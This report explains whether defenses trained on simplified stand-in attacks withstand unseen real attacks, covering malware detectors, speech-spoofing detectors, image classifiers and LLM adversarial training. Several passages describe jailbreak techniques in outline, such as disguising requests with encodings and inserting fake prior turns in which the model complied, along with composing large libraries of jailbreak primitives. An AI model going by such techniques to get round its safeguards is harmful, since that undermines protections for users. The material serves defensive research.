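# Can Defenses Trained on Simplified Attacks Stop Real Attackers They Have Never Seen?

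## What does it mean to train a defense on a simplified attack?

Many security systems rely on machine-learning classifiers, such as models that flag malicious programs or cloned voices. Attackers try to get past these models by altering their input until the model gives the wrong answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, and they count adversarial training among the most promising defenses. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model while building it and teaches it the correct label for each altered input. Real attacks are often slow or expensive to produce, so defenders often train on a simplified version, called a stand-in attack.

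For example, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) to tell malicious Windows programs from benign ones. The forest reads a row of 24,222 numbers for each file, such as which system functions the program imports and how often each byte value occurs. To prepare the forest for attack, the researchers altered the numbers for 1,500 malware samples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that nudges each number in the direction that increases a classifier's error. Because a random forest has no gradient to follow, they computed the nudges on a neural network that performed equally well. They then added the altered rows to the training data and retrained the forest.

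The attack they wanted to stop, a program called AIMED, edits the malware file itself, runs the result in an isolated machine to check that it still functions, and uses a genetic algorithm to breed better variants. Every file it delivers is working malware. None of the rows that PGD produced satisfied even the basic consistency rules that the researchers checked, such as the rule that the imported functions marked one by one cannot outnumber the file's total count of imports. The defender had therefore trained on examples that no real file could match. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that whether such training prepares a model for real attacks varied from one domain to another.

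### Files, numbers and the attacker's options

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this gap using two spaces. The problem space contains the actual objects, such as programs, recordings and texts, and the feature space contains the rows of numbers that the classifier reads. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its numbers x = φ(z).

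φ is easy to compute but usually impossible to reverse for software, because nothing guarantees that a program exists for a given row of numbers. For example, an attacker who adds a system call to change one feature must also give the call valid parameters and import whatever it depends on, and these additions change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, η. An attacker who aims for x + δ gets x + δ + η, and generally cannot work out η beforehand. This problem is mostly avoided with images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently, so changing the numbers directly changes the picture.

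An attack primitive is one simple operation on an object, such as inserting a block of bytes in a file. Formally, it is a function T that maps one object to another. A composition applies several primitives in order, first T<sub>1</sub>, then T<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to T<sub>n</sub>. The same terms apply to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as usually a combination of several techniques. For example, one primitive disguises a request with a text encoding, and another adds fake earlier turns of conversation in which the model complied.

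An attacker's capability set is the full list of modifications they can make. A real attack can use only those modifications and must still produce a working object, such as malware that runs or a cloned voice that speaks. Pierazzi and colleagues add that the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it and survive routine preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

A threat model is the set of changes that a defender assumes an attacker can make to an input. This report distinguishes the source threat model, which the defender trains on, from the target threat model, which the attacker uses at test time.

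An unseen attack is a method absent from training. For example, in ASVspoof 2019, a public competition in detecting fake speech, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) gave participants training speech from six synthesis and voice-conversion algorithms. The test set contained 63,882 fake utterances from thirteen algorithms, two from training and eleven new. The new algorithms may still share techniques with the training ones, so "unseen" is a matter of degree.

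An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the particular defense, which is separate from whether the defense has seen that kind of attack before. The eleven new speech algorithms were unseen, but nobody had tuned them against a given contestant's detector. Someone who runs PGD against a model trained on PGD may be fully adaptive while using a familiar method. The 2024 edition, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), moved some way toward adaptive attacks. It crowdsourced the attacks, and the contributors tested them on surrogate detectors.

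Both kinds of test are worth running. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team circumvented thirteen published defenses by designing an attack for each, a good reason to distrust results against stock attacks alone. They also describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimization. A defense that stops simple unseen tricks therefore has practical value, even if a determined opponent could still get around it.

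### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem with an attack nested inside it. For a training set of n examples the problem reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th input written as numbers, and y<sub>i</sub> is its correct label. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. The perturbation δ<sub>i</sub> is the attacker's change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change in 𝒮 that raises the loss the most for each input. The sum divided by n is the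 average of these worst-case losses over the data. The outer minimum is the defense, which searches for the θ that makes this average as low as possible.

PGD approximates the inner maximum. It computes how the loss changes with each number in x, moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside. Suppose 𝒮 lets each feature move by at most 0.1. If a feature starts at 0.50 and the steps carry it to 0.63, PGD returns it to 0.60. After several rounds of this, the defender updates θ on the attacked input, then restarts the attack against the updated model for the next batch. The malware experiment used a simpler procedure, adversarial retraining, which generates the attacked inputs once and adds them to the training data.

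The set 𝒮 contains the perturbations that the source threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every perturbation in 𝒮, then no permitted attack can fool the trained model. The formula does not include perturbations outside 𝒮. If the target threat model allows only attacks in 𝒮, successful training protects against them. Protection against any other attack would have to come from some regularity it shares with the attacks in 𝒮.

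To train on real attacks, a malware defender would have to replace x + δ with φ(T(z)) and take the inner maximum over every composition T that leaves the program working. That objective matches the actual threat, but it is far harder to compute. No gradient leads from the feature values back to the file, so each step of the attack requires editing the program, running it and checking the result.

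### What real attacks cost

Dyrmishi and colleagues timed attacks in three test domains: text, botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers), and malware. On text, DeepWordBug swaps characters, which produces visible typos, while PWWS and TextFooler substitute synonyms. FENCE alters records of botnet traffic and keeps related features consistent. MoEvA2 satisfies known constraints on malware features but never builds a file.

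| Domain | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

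The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the unrealistic ones. At these rates, generating 1,500 malware examples one after another would take three seconds with PGD and almost nineteen hours with AIMED. Generating new examples with AIMED for each of ten training rounds would take nearly eight days. The case for using a simplified attack is much weaker for text, where the realistic attacks take only four or five times as long and many defenders could accept the delay. The MoEvA2 row also shows that a slow attack can still fail to produce a real object.

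Producing realistic attacks for training takes human labor as well as computing time. For malware, researchers have to find file edits that preserve a program's function, which takes long experimentation, and they have to run the attack in a sandbox because it could damage their systems. For speech, Wang and Yamagishi (2023) report in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created* that more than ten organizations spent over six months assembling the synthetic and converted speech in ASVspoof 2019. Because synthesis methods keep changing, a defender may have to renew such a collection from time to time.

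Training a language model against real attacks is difficult because finding effective attack text takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compared their method with an earlier one that searches for an effective attack string during training. The earlier method needed 2,570 passes through the model for each attack string, 128.5 times the 20 that their substitute needed. Over the whole training run, the ratio was 299. Generating adversarial prompts still requires heavy computation, which *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives as the reason researchers turned to such substitutes.

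### Relaxations, components and libraries

The stand-ins in use fall roughly into three kinds, according to what the defender simplifies.

A relaxation lets the simulated attacker do things that are impossible in reality. The PGD rows in the malware case are relaxations, and so is the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A real attacker can choose only tokens, but the relaxed attacker can change each embedding directly, by a small amount up to a limit ε, and so can reach points that correspond to no text. This makes it possible to use gradients, so a few steps replace a search through exponentially many strings. However, the relaxed attacker can't do everything a real one can, because it must stay within ε of the original prompt, whereas a real attacker can append a long suffix or rewrite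 the request from scratch.

A component is one module of the real attack system, run by itself. Systems that synthesize speech from text, or convert one voice into another, usually end in a vocoder, the module that turns acoustic features into a waveform. Wang and Yamagishi extract the acoustic features from a genuine recording and pass them through a vocoder, which produces nearly the same recording with the vocoder's artifacts added. Most vocoders need no transcript or model of the speaker, so this is much easier than running a full voice-cloning system. The result contains no trace of the earlier modules, because its acoustic features come from a human voice, whereas in a real attack those modules predict them.

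A library is a collection of primitives that the defender composes into longer attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 primitives for jailbreaks: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 that support it, 17 that transform the text or its medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They built the library to test models, but note that the same procedure could generate data for developing safeguards.

Composing primitives produces many attacks with little engineering work because the number of chains grows much faster than the number of primitives. Ten primitives give 10 chains of one step, 10 × 9 = 90 chains of two different steps (order matters), and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 chains of three. That makes 820 attacks, and an eleventh primitive would add 291 more. Timm and colleagues instead treat each of the 21 supporting techniques as a switch that is on or off. The switches alone allow 2<sup>21</sup>, or about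 2.1 million, settings, and the whole library yields more than 100 million variants.

Such totals somewhat overstate how prepared the defender is. Some chains break the object or undo their own changes, and all 820 are built from the same ten operations. If the library lacks the attacker's preferred technique, no chain will include it.

### Three measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the defense. If an attacker edits 200 malware files that a detector used to catch and 50 now pass as harmless, the rate is 25%. A jailbreak attempt succeeds when the model gives the forbidden help. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its success rate is above 75% in at least one area of misuse.

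Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. In the malware example, the detector flags 150 of the 200 edited files, so its robust accuracy is 75%. Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% only if both are calculated on the same inputs. If the test also included 20 malware files that the detector missed both before and after editing, robust accuracy would be 150 out of 220, or 68%. Dyrmishi and colleagues leave such files out of their malware test. Robust accuracy also means little without clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, because a detector that flags every program scores 100% on edited malware.

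Speech researchers mostly use the equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each recording a score for how fake it seems, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A low threshold causes false alarms on genuine speech, and a high one lets fakes through. Take an invented test with 100 genuine and 200 synthetic recordings:

| Threshold | Genuine recordings flagged | Synthetic recordings missed |
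| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| 0.5 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| 0.7 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The two error rates meet at a threshold of 0.5, so the EER is 6%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. Finding this threshold requires knowing which test recordings are fake, which a bank or a phone company does not know when a new kind of fake arrives. It uses a threshold set on earlier data, so its actual error rate on the new attack can be much higher than the EER.

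## When should protection against one attack carry over to another?

If adversarial training succeeds, the model withstands every perturbation in the set it trained on. Outside that set, its robustness depends on how the new attack relates to the training attack and on what the model has learned to rely on. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) states this problem formally, using S for the source threat model and T for the target threat model (from here on, T no longer means a single attack operation). For each input x, S(x) and T(x) are the sets of versions of x that an attacker can produce under each threat model, including x itself.

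Let L<sub>T</sub>(f) be the expected loss of a model f, over all the inputs it might receive, when the attacker picks the worst version in T(x). L<sub>S</sub>(f) is the same quantity for the source attack, and L̂<sub>S</sub>(f) is its average over the training examples. The defender can compute only L̂<sub>S</sub>(f) but cares about L<sub>T</sub>(f). The difference between them has two parts.

The sample gap, L<sub>S</sub>(f) − L̂<sub>S</sub>(f), is the extra loss on inputs the model did not train on. The threat-model gap, L<sub>T</sub>(f) − L<sub>S</sub>(f), is the extra loss from facing the target attack instead of the source attack.

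Suppose a malware detector has a loss of 0.2 on its training files under the source attack, 0.3 on fresh files under the same attack, and 0.9 on fresh files under the target attack. The total gap is 0.7. The sample gap is 0.1 of that, and more training files would usually shrink it. The other 0.6 is the threat-model gap, which more files won't close while the defender keeps training on the same attack.

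In the simplest case, T(x) lies inside S(x). The target attacker then has no option that the source attacker lacked, so L<sub>T</sub> cannot exceed L<sub>S</sub>. For example, a defender who trains on changes of up to 0.1 is also protected against changes of up to 0.05. A relaxation is meant to contain the real attack in this way, but it usually contains only part of it. Long jailbreak suffixes, for instance, fall outside the limit on embedding noise.

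Dai and colleagues call a target "unforeseen" only if it strictly contains the source. This definition is narrower than this report's "unseen", but it can cover attacks that only partly overlap with the source. The defender can define the target T as everything in the source plus everything in the new attack, because a model that withstands all of T also withstands the new attack.

### Variation and the bound

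To limit the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of internal numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. They then define the variation of h across a threat model N:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x',\,x''\in N(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2$$

For each input, one finds the two permitted versions whose internal numbers lie farthest apart and measures the distance between them. Variation is the average of these distances. If it is large, an attacker can push the model's internal numbers a long way. The theorem states that, when T contains S,

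$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the internal numbers change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The bound holds because, for any input x, the worst target version and the worst source version both belong to T(x), so their internal numbers differ by no more than the largest distance within T(x). The classifier's outputs for the two versions therefore differ by at most σ times that distance, and the losses by at most σρ times it. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

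The right-hand side depends on the target attack, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore bound V(h,T) using V(h,S), which the defender can compute. They do this with an expansion function, an idea from *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021). An expansion function s never decreases, is never less than its input, and shrinks to zero as its input does. It must also satisfy V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor h that the chosen type of model could learn. If such a function exists, the threat-model gap is at most ρ·σ·s(V(h,S)). The defender can then lower this bound by reducing the source variation V(h,S), without knowing s or T.

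Variation regularization does this by adding a penalty to the adversarial training objective:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',\,x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual worst-case loss. To estimate the second, PGD starts from two altered copies of the input and adjusts them to drive the model's internal activations for the two apart. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts. The loss term is necessary because a model that gives every input the same answer has zero variation but is useless. On image benchmarks, the penalty generally raised accuracy under unforeseen attacks and lowered it on unaltered images.

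### A detector with two features

For example, a malware detector might read two numerical features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and flag a file when the score w·x = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> is above 0. The source attacker can raise or lower x<sub>1</sub> by up to 1 but cannot change x<sub>2</sub>. The target attacker can raise or lower both features by up to 1 each. If h is the score, variation is the difference between the highest and lowest scores an attacker can reach.

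With weights (2, 1), the source attacker can shift the score by 2 in either direction, so source variation is 4. The target attacker can shift it by 2 + 1 = 3, so target variation is 6. Suppose training moves the weights to (0, 3). The detector then ignores feature 1 and source variation falls to 0, but the target attacker can still shift the score by 3 through feature 2, so target variation stays at 6. The table also shows both attacks on one malicious file with features (2, 0.5).

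| | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (0, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source variation | 4 | 0 |
| Target variation | 6 | 6 |
| Score before any attack | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Score after the source attack | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Score after the target attack | 1.5 | −1.5 |

After retraining, the source attack no longer changes any score, so the detector looks perfect in the defender's own tests. But the target attack can now get this file through, which it could not do before. Variation regularization would encourage this change, because its penalty is proportional to the size of w<sub>1</sub> and does not depend on w<sub>2</sub>. No expansion function exists here, because it would have to equal zero when source variation is zero, and the weights (0, 3) give a source variation of 0 and a target variation of 6.

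The result is different if the target attacker moves only feature 1, by up to 2. Target variation is then twice source variation for any weights, so s(x) = 2x is an expansion function, and whatever the defender gains against the source attack carries over to the target attack. For example, changing the weights from (2, 1) to (0, 3) reduces source variation from 4 to 0 and target variation from 8 to 0.

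Even in this favorable case, the theory only limits how much the loss can grow, and that limit is small only if source variation is small. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't ensure that it is. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that robustness learned at one attack budget (the permitted size of the change) generalized poorly to other budgets. Models trained at small budgets failed against stronger attacks, and training at large budgets reduced accuracy on clean and weakly attacked inputs.

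In an intermediate case, the source attacker can move feature 1 by up to 1 and feature 2 by up to 0.1, while the target attacker can move both by up to 1. Target variation is then at most ten times source variation. For the weights (0, 3), target variation is 6 and source variation is 0.6, so the penalty now applies to w<sub>2</sub>. This guarantee is weak, but much better than none. It suggests that a stand-in attack should change every feature the real attacker might change, even if only slightly. That is difficult with malware, because a simulated attack may never change the features that a real edit changes as a side effect.

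Dai and colleagues prove a more general version for linear feature extractors and attacks that may change all the input numbers, up to a size limit. The extractor's strongest response to a change in any direction must be at most B times its weakest. If the limit applies to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, raising it from ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>2</sub> multiplies variation by at most B·ε<sub>2</sub>/ε<sub>1</sub>. With B = 3, doubling the limit multiplies variation by at most 6. If the limit applies instead to the largest change in any single number, the bound gains a factor of √n, where n is the number of inputs. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and the extra factor is about 55.

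### What the defender can and cannot check

An expansion function relates two particular threat models, so a defender who doesn't know the target can't verify that one exists. The weights (0, 3) show that success against the source attack is no evidence of such a function. Ye and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition. In every training set, the digit 0 has a red background and the digit 1 a blue one, and at test time the colors are swapped. The training data don't show whether the task is to recognize digits or colors. Background color is perfectly stable across the training sets but misleading at test time, so no expansion function can relate the training sets to the test data. Ye and colleagues conclude that without assuming some such relationship, nobody can guarantee generalization to unseen data.

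A defender can measure the relationship for attacks already at hand. Dai and colleagues did this with 315 snapshots of image classifiers for each of two source attacks, one limiting the overall change to an image and the other limiting the largest change to any pixel value. For larger attacks and for attacks of the other kind, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the measured points. This is encouraging because their theorem covers only linear extractors, and these classifiers were neural networks.

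Two of their other measurements are less so. Untrained, randomly initialized networks had a smaller slope toward attacks with a per-pixel limit than adversarially trained ones. The relationship therefore depends partly on the training, as it does when the two-feature detector moves its weight onto feature 2. When the source attack was StAdv, which bends an image by moving its pixels slightly, target variation rose steeply as source variation increased from zero, then more slowly. Halving a large source variation may therefore reduce target variation by much less than half.

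They also checked how well the fitted slopes predict the loss under the target attack. In the table, "overall" and "per pixel" describe what the attack limits.

| Source attack | Target attack | Predicted and true loss, standard adversarial training | Predicted and true loss, with variation regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | Per pixel, 16/255 | 12.85 and 2.44 | 3.64 and 1.76 |
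| Overall, 0.5 | Per pixel, 8/255 | 18.52 and 2.65 | 5.38 and 1.77 |
| Overall, 0.5 | Overall, 1 | 1.91 and 1.93 | 1.16 and 1.51 |

Most predictions were far too high, so a defender who relied on them would reject models that are fairly robust. In the last row, the true loss was higher than predicted, so the prediction was not an upper bound. The predictions are estimates without a guarantee, because the slopes came from a finite set of models and an approximate search for the largest distances.

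Dai and colleagues give a tighter bound that uses both threat models. It is based on the largest distance, measured between the model's internal numbers, from any target version to its nearest source version. In the two-feature example, this distance equals the size of w<sub>2</sub>, so it rises from 1 to 3 when the weights move from (2, 1) to (0, 3). It therefore reflects the harm, which target variation does not. Computing the distance still requires knowing the target attack, so it is most useful for comparing a stand-in with real attacks that someone has already collected.

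### Do compositions lie within reach of their parts?

A defender who trains on several primitives can draw on the theory of domain generalization, which studies models that learn from several data distributions and then face a new one. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, consider the convex hull of the training distributions, meaning every mixture one can make from them. When the correct labels follow the same rule everywhere, they bound the error R<sub>U</sub> on an unseen distribution by

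$$R_U\;\le\;\sum_i \pi_i R_i+\gamma+\varepsilon$$

R<sub>i</sub> is the error on training distribution i, and the π<sub>i</sub> are the proportions of the mixture closest to the unseen distribution. γ is the distance from that mixture to the unseen distribution, and ε is the largest distance between any two training distributions. Both distances measure how easily a classifier can tell two distributions apart. When the unseen distribution is inside the hull, γ is zero, and low error on the training distributions carries over to it if ε is also small. Dai and colleagues describe learning in this case as feasible.

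For an exact mixture of known attacks, the detector's miss rate is the average of its miss rates on each attack, weighted by how often the attacker uses it. Suppose a detector misses 5% of files altered by inserting bytes and 15% of files altered by renaming functions. If an attacker uses insertion on 70% of files and renaming on the other 30%, the detector will miss 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. The hull therefore covers an attacker who alternates between known primitives in any proportion.

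A composition, which applies both primitives to the same file, generally falls outside the hull. Suppose insertion raises feature 1 from 0 to 1 and renaming raises feature 2 from 0 to 1. The training files sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every mixture of them contains only those three points. A file with both changes sits at (1, 1). A simple rule that checks whether both features are raised separates it from every mixture, so γ is as large as it can be and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The defender can bring the pair into the hull by training on it as a separate distribution, but chains of three operations may still lie outside. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend diverse training data because each added distribution enlarges the hull.

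A detector can still catch an attack that falls outside the hull. For example, the weights (2, 1) may flag the file at (1, 1). *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) makes a similar point about a different hull, that of the individual training points. It argues that in high dimensions new samples almost always lie outside this hull, so position relative to it is a poor predictor of accuracy. For the hull of distributions, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that, in their setting, extrapolation takes far more computation than interpolation, though not significantly more data.

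With stronger assumptions about how the parts combine, training on single primitives could be enough. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study data described by several attributes, where some combinations are missing from training. They assume that each attribute contributes its own separate term to the log-probability of an input. A classifier built on that assumption can then handle any combination in the affine hull of those it has seen. An affine hull allows negative weights as long as all the weights sum to 1, so one can write

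(both primitives) = (insertion only) + (renaming only) − (neither).

The same subtraction works for longer combinations. With ten primitives that are each on or off, eleven training sets (the unaltered files and one set for each primitive alone) extend the guarantee to all 1,024 combinations, if order doesn't matter. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't extend beyond the affine hull. Each attribute value has to appear somewhere in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover an entirely new primitive.

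The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet for attacks. It requires every possible input to have some chance of appearing under every combination of attributes, but a file with a particular inserted block will almost never turn up among unaltered files. Primitives can also interfere with one another, as when an encoding scrambles text that an earlier step added. The guarantee also applies only to a special classifier, and ordinary training did much worse in the experiments when combinations were missing. On photographs of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, leaving one of the four combinations out of training reduced accuracy on the worst-handled combination from 62.3% to 43.0% with ordinary training, and from 86.0% to 78.7% with the special classifier. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 7.5% with ordinary training and from 74.7%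 to 58.7% with the special classifier. None of these data sets contains attacks, but the results for ordinary training are a reason not to assume that a detector will learn to handle unseen combinations by itself.

The defender could instead include the compositions in training from the start. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) studies a learner that specifies a collection of transformations and minimizes its worst error over all of them. With enough examples, that error comes close to the lowest that the chosen type of model can achieve. If the model starts with a linear layer, as most neural networks do, then learning with linear transformations, which include masking, rotation and their compositions, requires no more examples in theory than ordinary learning.

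Montasser and colleagues assume that the attacker must choose a transformation before seeing the input. This assumption fits a jailbreak suffix reused on many requests better than malware edited file by file. For a defender who doesn't know which transformations matter, they propose choosing a broad collection and seeking low error on as many of them as possible. The attacker might still use a transformation on which the model does poorly, or one missing from the collection.

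### Attacks that appear after deployment

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) gives guarantees for a learner that has no explicit description of the attack but has some form of access to it during training. A defender rarely has such access before deployment. New attacks may become public after deployment, and later work studies how to update a model when that happens.

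Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. The defender tolerates a higher loss for a grace period after each discovery, and must then bring the loss back down on every attack known so far. Their main theorem no longer requires one attack to contain the other. For any two attacks with permitted sets C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, the difference in loss satisfies

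$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

Here h gives the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts to probabilities. M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. The theorem holds with a probability that the defender chooses in advance, and choosing a higher probability makes D larger. Each maximum is the farthest that one attack can push the logits from their values on the clean input.

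This suits real attacks better, since stand-ins and real attacks often overlap without either containing the other. But the formula still includes the unknown attack's own push. In the two-feature example, with M = 1 and D ignored, the bound is 2 + 3 = 5 for the weights (2, 1) and 0 + 3 = 3 for (0, 3). The bound falls as the detector becomes easier to evade, so a smaller bound on the gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap.

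The penalty derived from the theorem measures the distance from the clean logits to the farthest attacked logits. It is always between half and all of the variation penalty, so the two methods are closely related, and both fail to penalize sensitivity that the known attacks don't exercise.

The new penalty helps a model keep its old defenses while it learns new ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained an image classifier against changes of limited overall size and then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone. Accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. Learning four attacks in sequence took about 27 hours, compared with 61 hours for training a model from scratch on the worst of the four for each image. The sequential model had higher average accuracy across the four attacks (58.9% versus 54.2%) but was slightly less accurate when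 each image faced its most damaging attack. On two other data sets, training from scratch did better.

A defender can only start updating the defense once somebody has noticed the new attack and can reproduce it for training. Until then, the defender relies on the initial training, and therefore on which stand-in attack was chosen first. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues would like it to be the attack most representative of future attacks, but they leave open how to measure the similarity between a known attack and a new one.

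## Do image classifiers resist kinds of distortion they were not trained on?

For images, the usual stand-in attack is a small change to the pixel values. A color image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and an ℓ<sub>p</sub> norm measures the size of the attacker's change δ to that list:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest change to any single number, written ℓ<sub>∞</sub>. The defender picks a norm and a limit ε. A common choice for small images is an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit of 8/255, meaning each color value can change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

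Projected gradient descent works slightly differently under each norm. Suppose an image has only two numbers and the loss has gradient (3, −4). With a step size of 1, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> version uses only the signs and moves by (1, −1), while the ℓ<sub>2</sub> version scales the gradient to length 1 and moves by (0.6, −0.8). If the total change reaches (6, −8) and the limit is 5, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> version clips each number separately to get (5, −5), while the ℓ<sub>2</sub> version shrinks the whole change to length 5 to get (3, −4).

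The two norms also permit different attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one color value by 127 levels, which far exceeds an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 image by 8 levels satisfies the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit but exceeds the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit, because the change has an ℓ<sub>2</sub> length of 1.74. Both limits exclude many ordinary changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can alter thousands of values by far more than 8 levels, although a person still sees the same object.

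### Snow, fog and compression

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of six attacks that defenders were supposed to keep out of training. One limits the ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm of the change to the image. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters the frequency coefficients that the compression format stores. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. Gradient descent tunes each distortion to cause errors. The tuned snowflakes were fainter than random ones and fooled the classifier more often.

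For each attack, the benchmark compares a model with models trained on that attack. Kang and colleagues add up the model's accuracy at six strengths, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on the attack achieves, and multiply by 100. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as models trained on the attack. The table shows some results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The limits are in levels on the 0–255 scale.

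| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Score against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Mean score against the six unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub>, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, limit 16, and ℓ<sub>2</sub>, limit 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

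Training on ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes improved scores against every unseen attack except fog. It helped even against warping and snow, which look nothing like pixel noise. But the mean score was about half of what specialist models achieve, and adding ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks to the training gained only 0.2 points while doubling the computation.

Raising the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit from 4 to 16 made the model better against the attack it was trained on and worse against the others, so a defender who tested only with ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks would pick the wrong model. Kang and colleagues also found that an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-trained model that looked safe against mild warping failed badly against stronger warping, so the strength of the test attack matters too.

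Adversarial training helped, but so did AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple edits and never optimizes an attack. It raised the mean score of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

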